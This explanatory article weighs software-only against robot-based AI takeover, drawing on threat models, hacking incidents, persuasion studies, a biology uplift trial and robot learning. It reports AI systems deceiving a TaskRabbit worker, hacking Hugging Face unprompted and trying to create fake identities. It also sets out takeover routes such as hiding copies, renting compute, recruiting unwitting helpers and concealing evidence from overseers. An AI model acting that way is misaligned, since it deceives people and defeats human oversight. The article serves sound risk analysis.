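# Why AI takeover using robots is thought to be further off than software-only AI risk

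## Software-only and robot-based takeover: what is being compared

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. No takeover has happened, but researchers treat it as a possible consequence of building AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Many of those who worry about it expect the first serious danger to come from systems that act through computers, money and people, and danger from AI-controlled robots to come later. This view combines several claims about technology, some of which could be false even if others are true.

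A takeover need not involve extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, Toby Ord argues that a permanent loss of control would probably be a catastrophe even if everybody survived. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, uses a narrower definition, in which "defeat" means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. "Takeover" here has Ord's broader sense.

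The usual reason for expecting an AI to attempt a takeover is misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with the wrong goal would resist shutdown and gather resources, because both would help it reach that goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls misalignment a real risk but objects that the standard argument assumes a machine with one narrow, coherent goal, which is not what Anthropic's researchers find when they study their models. This dispute is largely separate from the question of timing, which concerns what a hostile AI could do and when, regardless of how likely an AI is to become hostile.

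### The two kinds of scenario

Most of the AI at issue today is built on language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them hold a conversation, write software or work through a problem. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task through many steps on its own, running programs and sending messages.

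Software-only risk is catastrophic risk from an AI that acts through computers, networks, money and persuasion, with no robots of its own. In Ord's illustration, an AI hides thousands of copies of itself on badly secured computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and pays or blackmails people to work for it. It might then manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction. Ord points out that criminals have already managed the early steps using just the internet, but calls the final escalation more "speculative".

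Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as an arm, a vehicle or a drone. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap between robots and AI, though they concede that the term is partly a marketing device. A self-driving car falls in that overlap, while a welding arm that repeats one programmed movement is a robot with little or no intelligence, and a chatbot is an AI with no body. Unlike a chatbot, the car has actuators, the parts that turn a signal into physical motion or force, such as the motor in a robot's elbow or the valve in a pipeline.

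Karnofsky sketches a takeover that uses robots. In his scenario, companies and armies put AI systems in charge of cars, factory robots and military drones because doing so is useful. The systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow. Once they have a real chance of winning, they act together, using the machines they already operate to seize territory and build more equipment.

### Weapons, workers and hijacked machines

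Robots play three different roles in scenarios like this one, and an argument that one role is far off may not apply to the other two.

Fighting, the robot job familiar from films, takes less skill than one might think, since a drone that flies to a target and explodes does not need hands. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, describes weapons that identify, select and kill human targets without human intervention, and says the technology "is already here". Perlo and colleagues are more guarded, writing that militaries have deployed AI-controlled drones with lethal intent but that, as of 2025, fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat. On either account robot weapons already exist, so any argument that the danger from them is distant has to rest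 on how many there are, how much they do without a human operator, and whether an AI could get control of them.

An AI also depends on human labour. It runs on chips in data centres, the data centres need electricity, and people keep all of it going. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that few if any robots could repair an overhead power line, replace a failing server or drive a delivery truck, and that robots themselves break down and need people to fix them. To do without humans, an AI would need machines that could take over this whole range of tasks, in large enough numbers. Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, attract interest partly because they could in principle use the ladders, vehicles and tools that people already have. The case for a long delay is strongest for this kind of labour, because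 a workforce needs a broad range of skills as well as numbers and has to keep going for years, whereas a weapon may only have to work once.

Finally, an AI might use robots that belong to somebody else. Amodei mentions self-driving cars as existing machines that a hostile AI could seize, and Karnofsky imagines people manufacturing robots with hidden back doors without knowing whom the back doors serve. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants already inherited the language model's vulnerability to jailbreaking, meaning inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They have human attackers in mind, but an AI might exploit the same weakness. A hijacker does not need to design or build its own robots, so the timing of this danger depends on how many connected machines people buy and how well they secure them.

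Hijacking machines falls between the two kinds of scenario, because the break-in is purely software but the damage is physical. It also overlaps with the other uses of robots in a takeover. A hijacked military drone can serve as a weapon, for example, although a hijacked car is a poor substitute for a workforce because it can only drive.

### What "further off" means

Someone who says that robot takeover is further off than software-only risk may mean that AI will acquire the necessary physical skills later. By the 1980s, as Ord recounts, AI researchers had noticed that calculus and chess are much easier to implement on a computer than recognising a cat or picking up an egg. If that pattern persists, AI could surpass the best scientists at desk work while remaining clumsy in a kitchen. Lack of skill is also the obstacle that could disappear fastest, because robot control is largely a matter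 of software, and a better model can be sent as an update to every robot whose hardware is good enough to use it.

A different claim is that robots, however skilled, will take longer than software to become numerous. Copying software is almost free. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trains the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Each new robot needs its own motors, batteries, metal and place on a production line.

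How long it takes to get from few robots to many depends mainly on the doubling time, which is how long yearly output takes to double. If output starts at N₀ robots a year and doubles every T years, then after t years it is N₀ × 2^(t/T). For example, if output starts at a hypothetical one million capable robots a year and doubles every year, it passes one billion a year after ten years, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it doubles every two years, the same growth takes twenty years. Starting from ten million instead of one million removes only a little over three doublings. Disagreements about how fast factories can multiply therefore matter much more than disagreements about how many robots exist today.

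The remaining claim is that the robot stage depends on an earlier software stage. Many forecasts include an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The improved AI would then solve the robotics problems that human engineers had not. Amodei's essay describes a version in which AI systems without bodies speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots.

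This last claim is in tension with the other two. The more capable AI becomes during the software stage, the less time the skills should take, and the faster production might grow, perhaps to the point of an industrial explosion in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Someone can therefore accept that robots come second and still expect them to follow closely. Lee grants that an intelligence explosion is "entirely plausible", yet expects robots to do a large share of physical work only after a few decades, and any takeover to be gradual. The disagreement is over the length of the gap. Robots could also come first, if ordinary commercial investment produced large numbers of capable ones before any intelligence explosion began.

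All of these claims are about when a takeover could happen, not how bad it would be. An AI that ruled through human workers might hold power as firmly as one with a robot army. Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI takeover, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while depending on people for key physical tasks. Robots would make a narrower difference by helping an AI become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep running and multiplying with no humans alive. Until an AI reaches that point, killing everyone would also destroy the AI.

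### Killer robots and the correction

People imagined dangerous artificial beings with bodies long before AI existed. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, traces the idea to Talos, the bronze automaton of Greek legend that patrolled Crete and threw stones at invaders. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and its robots destroy their masters. The *Terminator* films have repeated the story since 1984, and many British news outlets use a picture of the Terminator when they discuss AI safety.

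This is partly because film and television need something to show, and an actor can play a machine that looks human. People also model intelligent beings on themselves and imagine machines doing the work of human servants. Some fictional AIs have no body, such as the mainframe computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), but they have not become the stock image.

The image has had some effect on what people think AI is. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, which asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things like learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. The researchers considered the robot answers less accurate, since many robots are not particularly intelligent and AI need not act physically.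 They worried that killer robots would distract the public from biased algorithms, which are a different concern from takeover.

In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described their worries about AI takeover in an article in The Independent. They imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and manipulating leaders, none of which requires a body. They placed autonomous weapons in the near term and superhuman AI further ahead, so they saw armed machines under human command as the earlier problem.

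The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reuses the list from 2014 almost word for word and adds what became the standard correction, that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It argues that even if robots were physically impossible to build, a very intelligent and very rich AI could pay or manipulate people to do its bidding. It gives the example of humans, who control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Ord made a similar point in 2020, blaming Hollywood and the media for the "major misconception" that a takeover requires robots. Ord observes that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan got their power by using words to make millions of others do the fighting.

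The correction is about what an AI would need, so it would be just as true in a world full of robots, and on its own it gives no reason to think that robots are far away. Ord's examples also leave open whether an AI could find followers, because those rulers were people who could meet their supporters face to face and take command of existing armies. Lee makes this objection, arguing that people trust old friends and those who resemble them, while an AI would need accomplices who kept a secret for months or years. Unlike Ord, Lee concluded from the shortage of robots that takeover of any kind is a distant prospect as long as humans control the physical world. Lee made an exception for automated military drones that go rogue or are hacked, and ranked that among the most plausible existential risks from AI.

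In 2026, Amodei called the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the idea that a very capable AI could take over the world. He replies that an AI could seize or build robots, and he doubts that it would need a physical presence at all, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

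## How an AI without a body could act on the world

An AI without a body can still send messages, run programs and move money. These actions can have physical effects if a machine or a person responds to them. The arguments that takeover does not need robots all rely on this, but they differ in how intelligent the AI has to be and how much its human helpers understand about what they are helping with.

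### Versions of the argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account of what an AI far more intelligent than any human could do. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay summarises the "cognitive superpowers" Bostrom describes. The AI could improve its own design, hack into software anywhere, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan so well that nobody catches it in time, and invent weapons that are cheap to build yet stronger than any army's. A program could do all of this through an internet connection, at least until somebody has to build the weapons.

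According to Lee's essay in Understanding AI, Bostrom's book spends less than three pages on how a takeover might work in concrete terms, and offers two possibilities. One is self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology that spreads before humans know what is happening, and the other is an engineered virus. Bostrom was deliberately brief, warning against "fixating too much on the concrete details" because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could.

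This depends heavily on the assumption that intelligence leads to power. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Lee makes the same objection, arguing that an expert on modern weapons who travelled back 100,000 years would probably not come to rule a nearby Neanderthal tribe, because the expert would starve or die in a fight long before making a gun. Lee attributes humans' power over nature to large societies with many specialists and tools, which a lone genius would lack.

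Karnofsky's own argument assumes AI systems only about as capable as skilled people working remotely, and relies on their number. He estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, each running for a year. He assumes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the computers that trained it could then do 10¹⁶ seconds of its work, or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine that many skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The figures are 2022 guesses about a system that did not exist, but the conclusion would hold even if they were fairly far off, since a hundredth of that number would still be several million workers.

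Numbers are also part of the answer to the Neanderthal example. Another part is that the time traveller arrives in a world without workshops, while AI systems would arrive in one that already has factories, laboratories and delivery companies, most of which sell their services to strangers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, points out that an AI that can talk to users could get their help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or just by asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also think it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

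The most detailed version is the takeover branch of AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, an AI called Agent-5 wins control through advice and lobbying. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Mass production of robots comes afterwards, reaching a million a month by the end of 2028, and the AI kills almost everyone only in mid-2030. The AI therefore gains power without using robots, and later relies heavily on them to manage without people.

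### Breaking into computers

Intrusion is the route with the most evidence behind it. Some programming mistakes let an outsider run commands or read files that should be off limits. Finding such a flaw and writing code to exploit it used to take a skilled person. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the company's highest danger level, "Critical", as the ability to find and exploit flaws that nobody else knows about in many well-defended, important systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. At the time, in August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, confirmed that Astra was the company's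 first model to reach it.

Criminals and spies have been using AI for hacking for some time. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. In 197 of them, AI only assisted a human. In the other 92, it did some of the attacking itself, including 25 attacks that it ran on its own. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder, and it lists AI use as confirmed in only about half of the cases. Even so, attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself rose from 0 of 27 in 2024 to 79 of 177 in 2026, which is hard to explain by better reporting alone.

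Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 1,200 websites in which some of the successful break-ins cost about $50. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that, the same month, Google's security researchers described an AI system that succeeded on its own but left plenty of traces, favoring speed over stealth. (Google and the database evidently define "fully automated" differently.) Such easily noticed attacks fit poorly with takeover stories in which the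 AI hides for months, though a criminal who wants quick money has little reason to be stealthy.

People chose the targets in nearly all of these attacks. The risk of a takeover depends more on whether an AI would break into systems without permission, and there is some evidence that it would. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, during testing, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

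Lee expected hacking to increase but was not very worried about it. Lee had asked a cybersecurity expert for the most significant attacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years, and the expert named three. In 2010 a computer worm slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, but utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. In 2021 an attack on the Colonial Pipeline's billing system stopped gasoline deliveries to the southeastern United States for a few days. Lee concluded that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not an existential threat.

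The first half of that hypothetical no longer looks far-fetched, but the second half has held up better. Getting into an infrastructure company's network is a long way from controlling its turbines, and the Ukrainian case shows how much people on site can do to limit the damage. Lee's list is still a fairly convincing argument that hacking alone would not defeat humanity.

The list of famous attacks on power grids is weak evidence that hacking would not help an AI take over. An AI in the early stages of a takeover would have little reason to cause blackouts, which would draw attention to it. In Karnofsky's account, it breaks into servers to run more copies of itself, and finds holes in its developer's security so that it can pretend to be working normally. Successful intrusions of this kind would not appear on the list.

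### Money and hired help

An AI could earn money by doing paid work online, trading on financial markets or selling inventions. It could also steal money. In November 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

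Money matters to the argument mainly because it buys computers and labour. Karnofsky notes that a customer can rent server time without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign contracts digitally or have a human ally do so. Even one escaped AI could therefore make a few copies of itself, earn an income and rent machines for more copies, while looking from outside like a small trading firm. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with plenty of computers and few AI systems. Identity checks at banks and cloud companies would be an obstacle, but perhaps not for long. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. According to Axios, these included attempts to create fake online identities.

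People can be hired without knowing who is paying them or why. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described a safety test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to click and type for the model, but AI agents can now do this themselves.

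Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of AI gathering people in one place. In one, language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited humans to it. In the other, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These examples are evidence that an AI could get errands done, but only weak evidence that it could get help with anything a helper would recognise as dangerous, because nobody involved took a serious risk or kept a secret.

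### Persuasion and the need for accomplices

Persuading people is harder than paying them for errands, but researchers have measured it more carefully. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

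These experiments measured how far people's stated opinions moved after a conversation. They don't show whether an AI could get someone to betray their employer, which is much harder than changing their view of a tax. People's attachment to an AI may be better evidence. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, so many of them demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI deliberately gathering supporters would do much better, since GPT-4o had not been trying to. But asking a company to restore a product involves little effort or risk, and it is unclear how many of those users would have done anything illegal for the model.

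Lee doubts that an AI could find loyal accomplices. The comparison with imprisoned crime bosses does not fully answer this doubt, because they usually had a gang before they went to prison and could threaten people outside with violence.

Another reply is that the AI could divide the work so that none of its helpers needs to be loyal. One person could rent a building, another sign for deliveries, and a third install the servers, each thinking it is an ordinary job. This works for tasks that look innocent in isolation. However, uninformed helpers may talk freely about what they are doing, and a large enough project would involve many people who could compare what they know.

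In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra raises the possibility of AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on an AI's moment-to-moment instructions. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and would not need specialist training because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee accepts that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything humans can, but does not think people would put up with it.

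### Institutions that rely on AI

In AI 2027, people go along with an AI called Agent-5 because they believe they are working for their own side, so it never has to recruit conspirators. Agent-5 belongs to OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing a Chinese competitor. Its advice is so useful that the company and then the government keep giving it more to do, and senior officials talk to it for hours every day. It makes sure its overseers never see any evidence that would make them stop.

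The scenario "AI 2027" addresses the objection that no text on a screen could make somebody betray their country. It leaves open whether even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person, and it doesn't include such persuasion in the story. Its AI, Agent-5, uses ordinary office politics and lobbying, and the scenario argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist.

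Physical work enters the story in 2028, when Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for the high pay. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. Lee doubted that people would accept this arrangement, but the story adds good wages and a national emergency.

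Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has also argued outside fiction that this step is plausible. In Rodriguez's summary, from the introduction to a podcast interview, the first country to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so states would be under great pressure to try. Unskilled workers taking instructions by phone could be an intermediate stage. If this argument is right, an AI would not have to hide its construction projects, because governments would be paying for them.

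There is little direct evidence for this route, since no government yet depends on an AI as much as the story requires. One incident does bear on whether an institution would notice an AI misusing its position. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its own systems had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The company then paused the training of new models for two weeks and added more monitoring of its agents, which was a stronger reaction than OpenBrain's in the story.

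Everything in this route depends on continued human consent, so people have many chances to withdraw it. In AI 2027, researchers catch Agent-5's predecessor working against them, a whistleblower tells the press, and a joint company and government committee votes only 6 to 4 to keep using the system. AI 2027 also has a second ending, starting from the same vote, in which humans stay in control.

### Inventing a weapon and building it

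Lee's best-known example concerns weapons. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb possible. He could not build one himself, so he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and when the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. Like Szilard, an AI with a brilliant idea for a weapon would need other people to build it, and those people would probably end up controlling the weapon.

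The example works well against Bostrom's nanotechnology. Lee cites a 2006 scientific review that concluded nobody could reliably predict whether machines that assemble objects atom by atom were feasible, and adds that there has been no meaningful progress since. The nearest existing technology is chipmaking, where a single factory costs billions of dollars. The example is less effective against AI 2027, in which the builders think they control the weapons but have put an AI in charge of them.

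It also assumes that the weapon takes a large project to build. A bomb needed a national project, but a pathogen might need only a few trained people and an ordinary laboratory. That is why biology appears in almost every version of the argument that an AI could be dangerous without robots. Lee accepts that an AI might trick a laboratory into making a virus, but points out that the AI would still need people afterwards to keep its data centres running.

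#### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps with hands-on biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to one of two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

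Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models helped most with keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, and people who had them generally got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74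 to 2.62.

The participants lacked more than knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show, rather than just describe, how to handle cells without contaminating them. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials. By the end of the study, participants who had used the models found them less useful than they had in the second week.

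The trial is therefore good evidence that hands-on work can hold back even a "software-only" plan, because models that beat experts on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. The models may still have made a difference that the trial missed, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, since Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials.

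The models are also out of date. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have judged later ones more dangerous. A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated its 2026 model Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold but not the higher, called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and again reported "some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that verdict, noted that it depends on evaluations that take a lot of human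 work.

These judgements are consistent with the trial because they concern newer models and, at the higher threshold, people with far more skill and money than the participants. Nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models with novices, so it is unclear how much of the gap between written tests and laboratory work has closed.

Beginners are probably the wrong people to study for takeover, because an AI with money could look for trained biologists or pay a commercial laboratory for work whose purpose it disguised. Skill would then be less of an obstacle, but Lee's problem would return in a different form, since trained biologists are also the people most likely to recognise what they are making. Laboratory automation, which Hong and colleagues did not test, might eventually reduce the need for either group.

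### Which routes need human hands

An AI can break into computers, and earn or steal money, without any human doing physical work on its behalf, as long as people keep the machines and the power supply running for their own reasons. The evidence from 2026 is also strongest for these routes. They mostly give the AI access, computing power and funds. They produce physical effects only through equipment that somebody has already connected, so an AI might shut down a power station this way but could not build one.

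An AI without robots needs people to make anything new, but how much those people have to know depends on the task. Someone who delivers a package or installs a server can know nothing about the plan. The factory workers in AI 2027 know that they are working for an AI and think it is on their side. Making a pathogen takes few people, but they have to be skilled, and it is hard to hide the plan from them. Lee's loyal conspirators are necessary only when a task is both obviously hostile and too large for a handful of people. That does limit secret weapons programmes, but an AI could still do a good deal with the help of people who never learn its purpose.

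## Why physical skills have been harder for AI to learn

An AI that didn't rely on people to do physical work would need machines that handle objects about as well as people do. Robots have learned this far more slowly than language models have learned to program, and how long robots stay behind depends on why they have been slower to learn.

### Moravec's paradox

Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. His explanation was that animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years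 old, and humans are not yet very good at it, so their performance is easier for a machine to match.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is to automate, because communication is also an old skill and computers exchange information much faster than people can. In Erdil's account, a skill is hard to automate if it is old and also mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that evolution kept refining the brain's methods for it. Plentiful data can make up for an AI's worse methods, since a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read. AI should therefore automate mathematics, research and software engineering early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs should not be as hard to automate because they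 don't need much dexterity. This ordering has held up so far, although language models could already program fairly well when Erdil wrote.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions the paradox, pointing out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ, and among those, whatever is easy for one will always seem hard for the other. Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives "false comfort" about robots. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of what computers could not do until their performance improved sharply around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough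 predated Moravec's book.

This criticism undermines the paradox as a general law, but robots do still struggle with things that nearly every child can do. The history of Moravec's own examples is more informative about when machines might learn such skills. Computers learned to recognise objects and robots have since learned to walk, but the argument from evolution gave no basis for predicting when either would happen. Handling objects is the main skill among his examples that robots have yet to master.

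### How a robot model turns images into movements

Most current attempts use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the name and the basic method. The team started with a model that had already learned, from web images and text, to answer questions about pictures. They then wrote robot movements as text. Each command consisted of eight whole numbers: one for whether the task was finished, three for how far to shift the gripper, three for how far to rotate it, and one for how far to open it. The team divided each range of movement into 256 steps, so the model needed only 256 "words" for moving. They trained it on both robot recordings and the original web material, because a model trained on robot recordings alone coped less well with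 anything new.

The team sent the model an image from the robot's camera and asked what the robot should do next to complete its task. The model output eight numbers, the robot moved a few inches, and the cycle repeated with a new image. A simple task might take dozens of rounds. The largest version was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second.

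*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the demonstration that convinced some of the team. They put a can of Coke on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although no robot recording had ever featured Swift. The model had combined something it learned from the web with a movement it learned from the recordings. But as Brohan and colleagues acknowledged, its physical skills were still limited to those in the recordings, so the robot could use web knowledge to work out where to put the can, but not to learn a new way of picking one up.

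Five roboticists left Google to help found Physical Intelligence, a company whose recent work shows how the recipe has changed. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Most of them belong to a vision-language model. Another 860 million make up an "action expert", a smaller network that generates a short run of future movements all at once. The robot typically carries out part of this run before the model looks again. During training, the engineers adjust the parameters θ to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, across all the recordings (in practice they use an approximation):

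log π_θ(a | o, C)

Here a is the next sequence of movements in a recording, o is the recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and C is the prompt. The model therefore learns to predict what the recorded robot did next, given its recent observations and its task.

The main novelty is in C. If the recordings mix skilful demonstrations with clumsy ones and failures, a model that imitates them all tends to average them and perform badly. Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model could then learn from poor attempts without copying them, because users can ask it to work fast, with high quality and no mistakes. When the robot is working, a separate model can break an instruction like "clean the kitchen" into steps, and another can draw what the scene should look like after each step. π0.7 then produces the movements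 to make the scene match the picture.

The robot model π0.7 could make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables without extra training for each task. A person could talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not learned to do. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at steering that robot. A skill can now carry over from one robot body to another, which makes each recording more useful. But someone still has to record the skill on some robot first.

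### The data gap

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no similar supply of training data. Chelsea Finn of Physical Intelligence told Michigan Public (2025) that there is no "open internet of robot data", so researchers often have to collect it themselves using robots.

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings came to about one year, and many people and robots together took just under a year to make it. At that rate, collecting an equivalent amount of robot data would take about 100,000 years. Similarly, a September 2026 article in Understanding AI put the largest openly available set at 3,500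 hours, which is less than five months.

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years assumes that data collection continues at the same rate, and he does not expect anyone to wait that long. If the world recorded one year of robot data this year and doubled the amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years after 17 years, since 2¹⁷ − 1 is 131,071. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect that much in ten years. Robots may also need much less data than chatbots, because a vision-language-action model has already learned from web data. But even if robots needed only 1% as much, they would still be short by a factor of 1,000.

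Much of the existing data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. The operator wears a headset or moves a matching pair of arms, and the robot copies the movements while a computer records them. This is slow because each recording takes as long as the task and occupies both a person and a robot throughout. For RT-2, according to Lee, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and its workers recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months, or about 20 a day for each robot.

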